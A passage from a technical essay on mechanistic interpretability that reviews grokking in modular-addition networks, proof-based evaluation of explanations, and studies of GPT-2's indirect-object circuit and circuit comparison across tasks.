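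Late in circuit formation, the network had a circuit that worked for pairs it had never seen, but it still failed on those pairs because memorized answers interfered. It had competence without performance, and researchers could see both the circuit and the interference inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf cite this case as their example of interference as an auxiliary factor. It meets their criterion well because the components that caused the failures were not the ones that later explained the successes. The training pairs stayed the same throughout, so the jump in accuracy did not come from new information.

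The restricted loss keeps only patterns that depend on a + b, and whoever designed that filter already knew that the answer depends on the sum. This may help the network somewhat, but the filter alone does not produce right answers, because the restricted loss was still high during memorization, when the filter was the same.

A more serious reservation is that the competence emerged gradually. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the general circuit was still improving as the memorized answers were removed. The team also knew which frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network, and they acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when test performance would jump. An examiner with only the test scores at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that the network had just memorized its training pairs.

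When a network replaces memorized facts with a compact circuit that connects them, Beckmann and Queloz call this "principled understanding". The word "understanding" is contestable for a network that can only add modulo 113, but the underlying distinction is the same one Millière and Rathkopf draw between memorized sums and a general algorithm.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Not every network that learns this task seems to use the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers with p = 59. They named the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. They also found what looked like a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention was constant, so that it always gave a and b equal weight.

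The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between a and b on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the answer. The score for one frequency is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, the factor is close to zero, and the network's outputs at that frequency hardly distinguish the answers. Modulo 7, the pairs 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. At k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for the first pair but only 0.22 for the second, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite. At k = 2, it is 0.62 for the first pair and 0.90 for the second, so the two frequencies compensate for each other.

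The trained network used more than one circle. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of the pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%. Someone who had found only one circle would have correctly described a mechanism with large blind spots, but would have been wrong to conclude that the network had those blind spots too.

Later work has questioned whether these are really two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four types and found that those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention. They argue that both use the Pizza's midpoints and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common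 method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In a network with p = 59, for example, neurons with frequency 15 favour numbers about four apart. Neurons with other frequencies favour other spacings, and only the right answer fits them all.

Yip and colleagues found that even a single network can be hard to label as a Clock or a Pizza. The scores of a supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock's formula better than the Pizza's (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86). Its neurons also carried weaker waves at twice their main frequency, which made up for the Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers.

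These accounts differ on how the network combines the two numbers. In all of them, the network represents numbers as waves at several frequencies and gives its highest score to a + b, which is all that a claim of competence requires. We can therefore be more certain that these networks can add than about exactly how they do it.

### From mechanisms to proofs

A good enough description of a network should make it possible to prove how accurate the network must be. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a different task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and copies what it attends to, so the model nearly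 always outputs the largest number.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a percentage from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this percentage cannot be higher than the network's true accuracy over all inputs. Wherever the description leaves something out, the program gives the unexplained part the value that does the most harm to the answer. This is a much harsher test than average ablation.

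The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without any understanding of how it works. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To cover the input 50, 12, 30, 7, the proof only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one of the other two, such as 50, 12, 12, 7. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

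Using more of the mechanism reduces the work to about 2 million operations, but it also lowers the best guarantee to 70.2%. The networks are just as accurate as before, but the guarantee falls because the description simplifies several matrices that the network multiplies together, and each simplification introduces a small error. In the real network these errors mostly don't build up, but no one has a short explanation of why, so the proof has to allow for the worst combination. A guarantee can therefore be low because the explanation is poor, even when the model is accurate. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to be a major obstacle in larger models.

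*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly uses such proofs to grade explanations. A good explanation should give a high guarantee of accuracy from a short proof. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to settle a dispute between two earlier teams, who had explained the same kind of network differently. The networks received two ways of rearranging five objects and had to give the result of doing one after the other. Like modular addition, this operation combines the elements of a group. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. Their own, which combined parts of both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the proof took a third of the time needed to test every pair of rearrangements.

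For modular addition, Yip and colleagues filled the gap left by the 2023 analysis by showing that the perceptron approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to the area under a curve. From the weights alone, they proved that the error of this approximation in their main network was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%. Their proof bounds the error in one step of the computation, not the accuracy of the answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from cosine or square waves almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows without limit, but a trained network has a fixed number of neurons and imperfect waves.

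The easiest way to prove that a particular network can add modulo 113 is still to run all 12,769 pairs. This doesn't require knowing the mechanism, although the mechanism explains the finished network's competence and shows how it formed before the test scores improved. Short proofs would be most valuable when there are too many inputs to run, but they too require an exact definition of the inputs and of the right answer for each. We have both for modular addition, but nobody can list every note a nurse might write or give a formula for when a note should raise an alarm.

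### Taking a language model's weights apart

The proofs depend on descriptions of a network's weights, but most work on language models describes their activity on a sample of text. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and their collaborators try to describe a language model's weights. They argue that methods based on activity replace the network's computation with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on other kinds of text.

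Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. They split its 24 main weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. A second network learns to estimate which pieces matter for each token. Training favours a split in which few pieces matter at a time and the others can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average token needs 205 of them.

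Many of the pieces have a recognizable function. One in the second layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but mostly affects the output when "it" or "there" came before. It works together with other pieces that respond to "it" and "there". Another strongly influences how much attention goes to recent tokens across several attention heads at once, so analyzing one head at a time would have missed part of its effect.

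The description is much less complete than the one for modular addition. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. With all the pieces but without the remainder, it was 2.72. When the researchers kept only the pieces estimated to have some importance for each token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. In the addition network, by contrast, removing everything the description left out had improved the answers.

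Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces, much as Gross and colleagues assumed the worst about whatever they couldn't explain. They measured how far the output moved from the original model's, on a scale where setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. The difference was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. The researchers doubt that a good description should hold up under every such weakening, since a network may depend on some of its parts cancelling out. But a proof like Gross and colleagues' would have to allow for these worst cases, and with differences this large it could guarantee very little.

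This method also still depends partly on the sample of text. The pieces belong to the weights, which are the same for every input, but a network trained on ordinary text estimates which pieces matter, and its estimates may be wrong for other kinds of text.

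## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2

The small networks that add modulo 113 learned only that task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the mechanism behind an ability that a language model had learned from ordinary text. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary, the recipient, is the indirect object of "gave".

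Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Every prompt mentions the recipient once and the giver twice. In half of the patterns the recipient's name comes first ("When Mary and John"), and in the other half the giver's does. Their score is the logit difference:

d = logit of the recipient's name − logit of the giver's name

A model's probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logits, so the recipient's name is e<sup>d</sup> times as probable as the giver's. If only these two names could come next, the recipient's would have the probability

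p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the recipient's name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. So p, the probability of the recipient's name when only the two names are counted, is 97%. GPT-2 small preferred the recipient's name on 99.3% of the prompts. The full probability of that name averaged 49%, because the sentence could also continue with a word such as "the".

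### Seven kinds of attention head

Researchers say that a head attends to the earlier words from which it copies most of its information. The circuit contains 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy "John" to the next word, "and" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
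| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the "and" after the first one, which also gives its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
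| Backup name movers | 8 | Do the name movers' job when those are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen later components but not what it sends to the others. The replacement activations came from similar sentences with three different names, such as one in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi gives someone a drink. Because no name repeats, these sentences contain no clue to a right answer.

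The name movers had the largest direct effect on the logit difference. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the team calculated what each would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team then looked for what directs the name movers to the recipient and found the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). These heads pass on the giver's name and the position of its first mention, and the position matters more.

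When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model would not have revealed these backups.

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit implements a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
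3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

This algorithm doesn't depend on the place, the object or the order of the names, so it should work for many sentences outside the 15 templates. It also implies that the model should fail when both names occur twice, because step 2 removes both.

### Three tests of the circuit

The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the activity of every head outside it with averages over the sentences with three names, but they left the multilayer perceptrons running. GPT-2 small can't do the task without the perceptrons after the first layer, so the circuit's 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

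The gap between the whole model's average logit difference and the circuit's was 0.46, which gives the circuit a faithfulness of 87%.

Completeness requires them to stay close when the same heads are missing from both. Suppose a model had two separate circuits, each sufficient to produce the answer. A researcher who had found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. But with that circuit disabled, the model would carry on as before, while the researcher's description would have nothing left. So for every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

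|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The 26 heads form about 67 million such sets, too many to try. The gaps were small when K was a random set or all the heads of one kind. But a search that added heads to K one by one to maximize the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal score. The circuit therefore fails this test, though the researchers could not make sense of most of the sets responsible.

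Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal made its contribution visible. Removing the head as well then changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference in every case. This threshold is low, but it excludes heads that do nothing.

A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1 on the faithfulness test. By that test alone it is better than the published circuit, but it is easier to show that it is incomplete.

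### When both names occur twice

All three tests used the original 15 templates. Wang and colleagues also tested the prediction about repeated names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model's average logit difference fell to 1.23, and it preferred the giver on 23.4% of prompts. Adding a sentence was not enough to cause this, since when the added sentence mentioned the giver again instead of the recipient, the average was 3.64 and the model preferred the giver on only 0.4% of prompts.

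So the researchers had used the circuit to find a real weakness. But an algorithm that removes both names provides no basis for choosing between them, and GPT-2 small still chose the right one about three times out of four.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the full model and the isolated circuit on two types of such prompts, with 200 prompts of each type. The DoubleIO prompts (IO stands for indirect object) add "Mary was happy" before the last clause. The TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so the recipient's name occurs three times and the giver's twice.

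| Average logit difference | Original prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Isolated circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

By the formula above, the model's 2.118 on DoubleIO corresponds to a probability of 89% for the right name, down from 97% on the original prompts. The circuit outperforms the model on both variants, although it should have failed on them. On TripleIO it does even better than on the original prompts.

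The ablation explains this. In the original sentences only the giver's name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues needed the duplicate token heads only at the second "John". Their circuit keeps those heads active there and replaces their activity with averages everywhere else. On a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive information only about the giver's repeated name, and the name movers attend to "Mary".

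In the whole model, both signals get through. The S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the whole model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

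The circuit's high score does not show that GPT-2 small has a hidden competence at identifying the recipient. Restricting the duplicate token heads to the second "John" determines in advance which of the two repeated names the circuit will suppress, and that is the hard part of the task. A fair test of hidden competence must remove an obstacle without supplying the ability being tested. This one supplies the ability, so it cannot show that the second "Mary" merely interferes, as memorized sums interfered with the addition network's general method.

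Millière and Rathkopf's criterion leads to the same conclusion. The S-inhibition heads explain the model's success on the original sentences, and on DoubleIO prompts the signals about "Mary" lower that name's score through the same heads. The weakness is therefore part of the mechanism behind the model's success. GPT-2 small seems to identify indirect objects partly by detecting repeated names, which is a narrower ability than the task's name suggests.

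### Same heads, different algorithm

Nainani and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' method to look for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts. They found no new name movers, and the same S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. All 26 heads of the original circuit reappeared. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten extra connections to carry information about the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit needed another ten for the third. These circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

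All the heads in the new circuits therefore also appear in the old one, as do 92% and 85% of their connections. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is a fair conclusion about the heads, since the search could have found others and did not. The percentages for connections are weaker evidence, because the team started with the original 110 connections and only added to them, bringing the totals to 120 and 130.

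The results also suggest that the three-step algorithm is an incomplete explanation. On DoubleIO prompts, the model marks both names as repeated, and the algorithm doesn't explain how it then chooses between them. Nainani and colleagues traced part of the choice to head 2.2, a previous token head that responds mostly to whichever person the sentence names first. Both the model and the new circuit did better when the recipient was named first. The researchers left the rest of the mechanism to later work.

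As a defender of the algorithm could point out, Wang and colleagues meant it only for sentences in which one name repeats. But on those sentences, several rules give the same answer: "remove every repeated name", "suppress the name before the last verb", and a rule that also takes account of who came first. The original prompts could therefore show that these heads produce the answer, but not which rule describes what they do.

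### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues, who call this the most studied circuit in any language model, found that its score depends heavily on the ablation method, even with the original sentences. The published 87% comes from replacing the output of whole heads with averages. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads, so replacing individual connections and keeping the word positions they specified would match their hypothesis better. That raised the median score well above 100%. Using values from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered the score, as did ignoring the positions.

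*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) took the replacement activity from sentences in which the other person was the giver. The circuit then had a logit difference of 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the whole model.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher percentages, and that the circuit scores tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. They conclude that the circuit matches the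 model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct ablation. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. It reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input therefore changes nothing, which would leave it out of the circuit, but setting them to zero breaks the model, which would include it. As with the dose sentences, ablating with averages means the GPT-2 circuit doesn't have to include the parts that establish what kind of answer is needed, here a name. With zero ablation, it would have to include them.

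The 26 heads still clearly matter for the task. With activity from sentences with the other giver, 100 random sets of heads from outside a similar circuit averaged −1.97, meaning they favoured the wrong name. But a score such as 87% depends on both the circuit and the ablation, so anyone citing it in a safety argument would have to specify both.

### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

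An average can also hide rare failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 sentences that supplied the replacement activity. For each of the million pairs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. The divergence is 0 when the circuit gives every possible next word the same probability as the model does, and it grows as their probabilities move apart.

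The average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

This test is arguably unfair, because the replacement sentences could mention a different place and object, and the circuit was never meant to decide whether a name or "them" comes next. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso answer that the published explanation gives places and objects no role, so replacing them should do no harm. They also repeated the test with matching places and objects. The circuit did much better, with the average falling to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. In all ten of the worst cases they list, the model's first choice was the recipient and the circuit's was the giver. For example, when a sentence about Alicia and Steven having fun at a hospital ended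 "Steven gave a kiss to", the circuit's first choice was "Steven".

The prompts used only eight objects, and the circuit did especially badly with "kiss" and "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. They didn't test this mechanistically, and "basketball" is also among the worst cases.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined the rare sentences that the model gets wrong, 884 out of 100,000. When they replaced activity outside the published circuit with averages, the circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the прompts the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right answer. In this respect the circuit resembles an idealized speaker, who doesn't make the slips that real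 speakers make.

The model's errors had traceable causes. Zhang and colleagues added heads at 63 further positions to the circuit. On new prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same size, the circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. For the 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced, they replaced the information from the object, such as "bone", with what "snack" would have supplied. This restored the right name in 107 cases. Much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which in the three-step algorithm respond only to repeated names.

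The model errs on less than 1% of prompts from the templates, so none of this makes much difference for a typical one. It does matter for using the circuit to predict failures, because the algorithm leaves out the information that causes many of them.

### Families of prompts

The published circuit, like most circuits, combines evidence from many prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. If one of these is a head attending to some word, the method tries to find the smallest set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending to that word. It then repeats the search for the heads that made those contributions. This takes a single run of the model and no replacement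 sentences.

The team used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept those the model answered correctly. They grouped the circuits by the number of connections and signals the circuits had in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, depending on whether the giver or the recipient came first. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed many groups that followed the wording. The circuits in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, didn't divide cleanly by either name order or wording.

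Both families in GPT-2 small use head 9.9, one of the original name movers, but different signals direct its attention. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that signal. This can't work when the recipient comes first, and the circuit then relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals after examining other texts in which they were strong. Franco and colleagues treat these descriptions as suggestive, but the split into two families doesn't depend on them.

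Earlier findings had suggested that name order matters. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reported subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders, and Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit scores consistently higher when the giver is named first. The three-step algorithm treats the two orders alike, so it may summarize two overlapping procedures.

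Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found similar limits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* when they varied the number of people, the syntax or the kind of name. For seven pairs of task versions in GPT-2 small, they tested each version's circuit on the other version's prompts, and in every pair at least one circuit failed. This does not necessarily mean that the model performs a different computation for each version, because Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation in a copying task.

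### Behaviour, components and algorithm

The claim that this circuit generalizes could mean that the behaviour, the components or the algorithm stays the same on new prompts, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

Running the model is enough to test the behaviour. When both names occur twice, GPT-2 small still usually prefers the recipient, but by a smaller margin. A circuit's own score can't replace this test. In the TripleIO results, the isolated heads performed as well as before, while the model's margin fell by almost two thirds.

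To show that the components generalize, researchers have to intervene on the model while it processes the new prompts. Nainani and colleagues did this and found that the model used the same heads. But a head can serve more than one computation. Franco and colleagues studied the task in a multilingual model and found that it used many of the same heads for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but with partly different signals. Knowing that a model reuses heads helps an engineer decide where to look or intervene when the prompts change, but it isn't enough to predict the model's answer.

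Only the algorithm could be used to predict where the model will fail, and it has to be right about prompts that played no part in finding it. The three-step version correctly predicted that repeating the recipient's name would hurt the model's performance. It did not predict that the model would still mostly succeed, or that the order of the names and the object would affect the result. Similarly, a hospital that knew only which heads compare a dose with a limit could monitor those heads on the ward's own notes, but to predict which notes the model would get wrong, it would need a rule that had already held up on other kinds of notes.

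## Comparing circuits across inputs and tasks

A model with a general ability to compare doses should be able to do so however a nurse words the note. Researchers can look for this ability by finding the circuit the model uses for each kind of wording and comparing the circuits. Finding the same mechanism each time supports the claim that the ability is general. If each wording has its own mechanism, the model may only have a collection of special methods, with none for an unfamiliar wording. But researchers first need a way to tell whether two circuits are the same, which is more difficult than it seems.

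### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt is a meaningless list: five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the sixth word, and meaning and grammar don't help it do so.

The team used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They sorted words into four bands by how often each appears in the training text, with 703 words of matched lengths in each band. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each model and condition, they ran Conmy and colleagues' search three times on fresh samples of prompts, which produced 75 circuits. The four larger models gave the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every condition, while the smallest did so between 30% and 67% of the time.

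The circuits initially seemed specialized, as if the model copied rare words in one way and common words in another. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare words were larger. In the largest model, circuits from low-frequency bands were correct on 92.1% of high-frequency prompts, but circuits from high-frequency bands were correct on only 71.7% of low-frequency prompts.

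To test this, the researchers took the connections that appeared in all five conditions, a strict core, and added the connections that only one condition had. If the connections unique to rare words did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly there. The measure was

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other four conditions ÷ gain on the condition the connections came from

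In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, so the transfer efficiency was 0.97. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one point.

| Model | Average share of a circuit's connections found in all five conditions | Accuracy of the strict core, relative to the full circuit | Transfer efficiency |
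|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% | 0.97 |

The strict core alone is not enough, especially in the largest model. But the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, because the differences between the circuits don't correspond to different functions.

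Redundancy probably explains why searches on different prompts find different connections. If two connections carry the same information, the search can delete one with little effect, but then has to keep the other. Which one it deletes can depend on small differences between prompts. Repeated searches on the same band fit this account. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet across the five models the circuits did about as well on each other's samples as on their own.

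The team also swapped internal states. They ran a model on prompts from two bands, copied the residual stream at the last word from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed to the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, the output changed at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band. However, these figures come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the state may already contain the answer. The swaps therefore show that the model stores its answer in the same form for rare and common words. They are weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way, and the transfer results matter more for that question.

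### Scoring components or connections

A common way of scoring circuits would have hidden all of this. It keeps a component's whole output if any of the component's connections belongs to the circuit. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the search selected only two of those connections, this method also restores the other 48, so information can travel by routes that the circuit supposedly leaves out.

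In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the strict core's accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. A researcher who saw only the second figure could take the core for a complete circuit common to all five conditions. They would have no reason to suspect that most of the necessary connections were missing, or that several different sets of connections could complete the circuit.

The experiment has one important weakness, which Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge: they had no case of real specialization on which to try their tests. They tried to create one by reversing the order of the task, but the model they tested got none of those prompts right. Leaving out the ten unrelated words didn't help either, because the model apparently used the same mechanism. So we don't know how reliably these tests would detect two mechanisms if a model had them. Copying random words is also an extremely simple task.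 No one has run this kind of transfer test on the families of circuits that Franco and colleagues found for indirect objects, which could turn out to use the same mechanism or different ones.

The one real difference between rare and common words was that the models' answers settled later for rare words, 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common ones. This looks like the same mechanism taking longer, though the cause is unknown.

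### Grammar and reasoning

Grammar is a harder case because it covers many tasks that have little in common on the surface. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network, a set of regions that respond to both syntax and word meaning but not to mathematics or reasoning. Others dispute this. Mahowald and colleagues drew on the idea to distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence in language models. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, and functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge and keeping track of a situation.

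If language models were organized like the brain on this account, circuits for formal tasks would resemble one another and differ from circuits for functional tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested this on ten tasks:

| Kind | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" |
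| Formal | Gendered pronouns | "The heroine went home because" → "she" |
| Formal | Negative polarity | "The customer that the managers liked has" → "never", not "ever" |
| Formal | Word categories | "Roses are a type of" → "flower" |
| Formal | Made-up words | One "trult", two → "trults" |
| Functional | Indirect objects | Mary or John, as in the GPT-2 studies |
| Functional | Tracking objects | Which object is in Box F |
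| Functional | Coloured objects | The colour of one object in a list |
| Functional | Greater-than | A war that began in 1842 ended in 18… → above 42 |
| Functional | Capitals | "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |

They used five open models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters: Llama-3, Qwen-2, Mistral, OLMo and Gemma-2. For each task they estimated the effect of every connection from the model's gradients on 500 examples. They then took the smallest set of top-ranked connections with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Their version of faithfulness also takes account of how the model scores when all its activity comes from a contrasting prompt:

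faithfulness = (circuit's score − contrasting score) ÷ (whole model's score − contrasting score)

In the team's illustration, a model favours the made-up word "trults" over "trult" by 3.51 when the prompt calls for the plural, and by −2.41 when all its activity comes from a prompt that calls for the singular. The difference is 5.92. A circuit that scores 3.29 recovers 5.70 of that difference, so its faithfulness is 96%. A circuit that contributes nothing has a faithfulness of 0.

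Hanna and colleagues first compared the circuits' parts, dividing the number of connections two circuits have in common by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Most of the artificial circuits they built to estimate chance overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02, so the real circuits have more in common than chance would predict. But the formal circuits resemble each other only slightly more than they resemble the functional ones. Every circuit contained all the model's multilayer perceptrons, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran between these perceptrons.

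The team then compared what the circuits do by running each task's circuit on the other tasks' prompts. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when circuits were run on tasks of the other kind. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits solved them best, the five formal tasks formed a group of their own.

The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or of neurons. With whole components, the circuits for agreement and negative polarity solved each other's tasks and did fairly well on pronouns and made-up words. These results need some caution because, as in the copying experiment, a circuit of whole components keeps all their outgoing connections. These circuits also contain about a quarter of the model on average. But this should help a circuit on every task, so it doesn't readily explain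 why grammar circuits do better on grammar than on reasoning.

### What this means for grammatical competence

The models scored 92–98% on agreement and at least 98% on negative polarity, which is direct evidence that they can do these tasks. The circuits suggest that evidence about one grammatical ability doesn't extend very far to another. When researchers count individual connections, a circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another. Finding the mechanism for agreement therefore reveals very little about how the models handle "ever" and "never". Prompts like "The keys on the cabinet" also don't test nested sentences.

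The results don't count against grammatical competence either. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms rather than one undifferentiated network. Such a collection can still give a model competence, and requiring a single network because people may have one would be mechanistic chauvinism. But the findings do make it harder to defend a claim about grammar in general using evidence from one circuit. Such a claim needs evidence from a range of grammatical tasks, or evidence that a mechanism transfers between them.

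### Why transfer is better evidence than overlap

Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits for nearly identical tasks. Three versions of greater-than used the years of a war, the price of a purse, and a list of rising numbers. In Llama-3 8B, the circuits for these versions overlapped by only 0.25–0.31, although earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that the circuit for one version could perform the others. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital overlapped by about 0.5, but transfer was almost perfect. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that a model uses different mechanisms.

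High overlap between circuits is also weak evidence for a common mechanism. If every circuit includes every perceptron, we learn little about any particular task from that overlap. Attention heads can also perform different functions on different prompts, as in GPT-2's two procedures for identifying indirect objects, and some heads serve several tasks.

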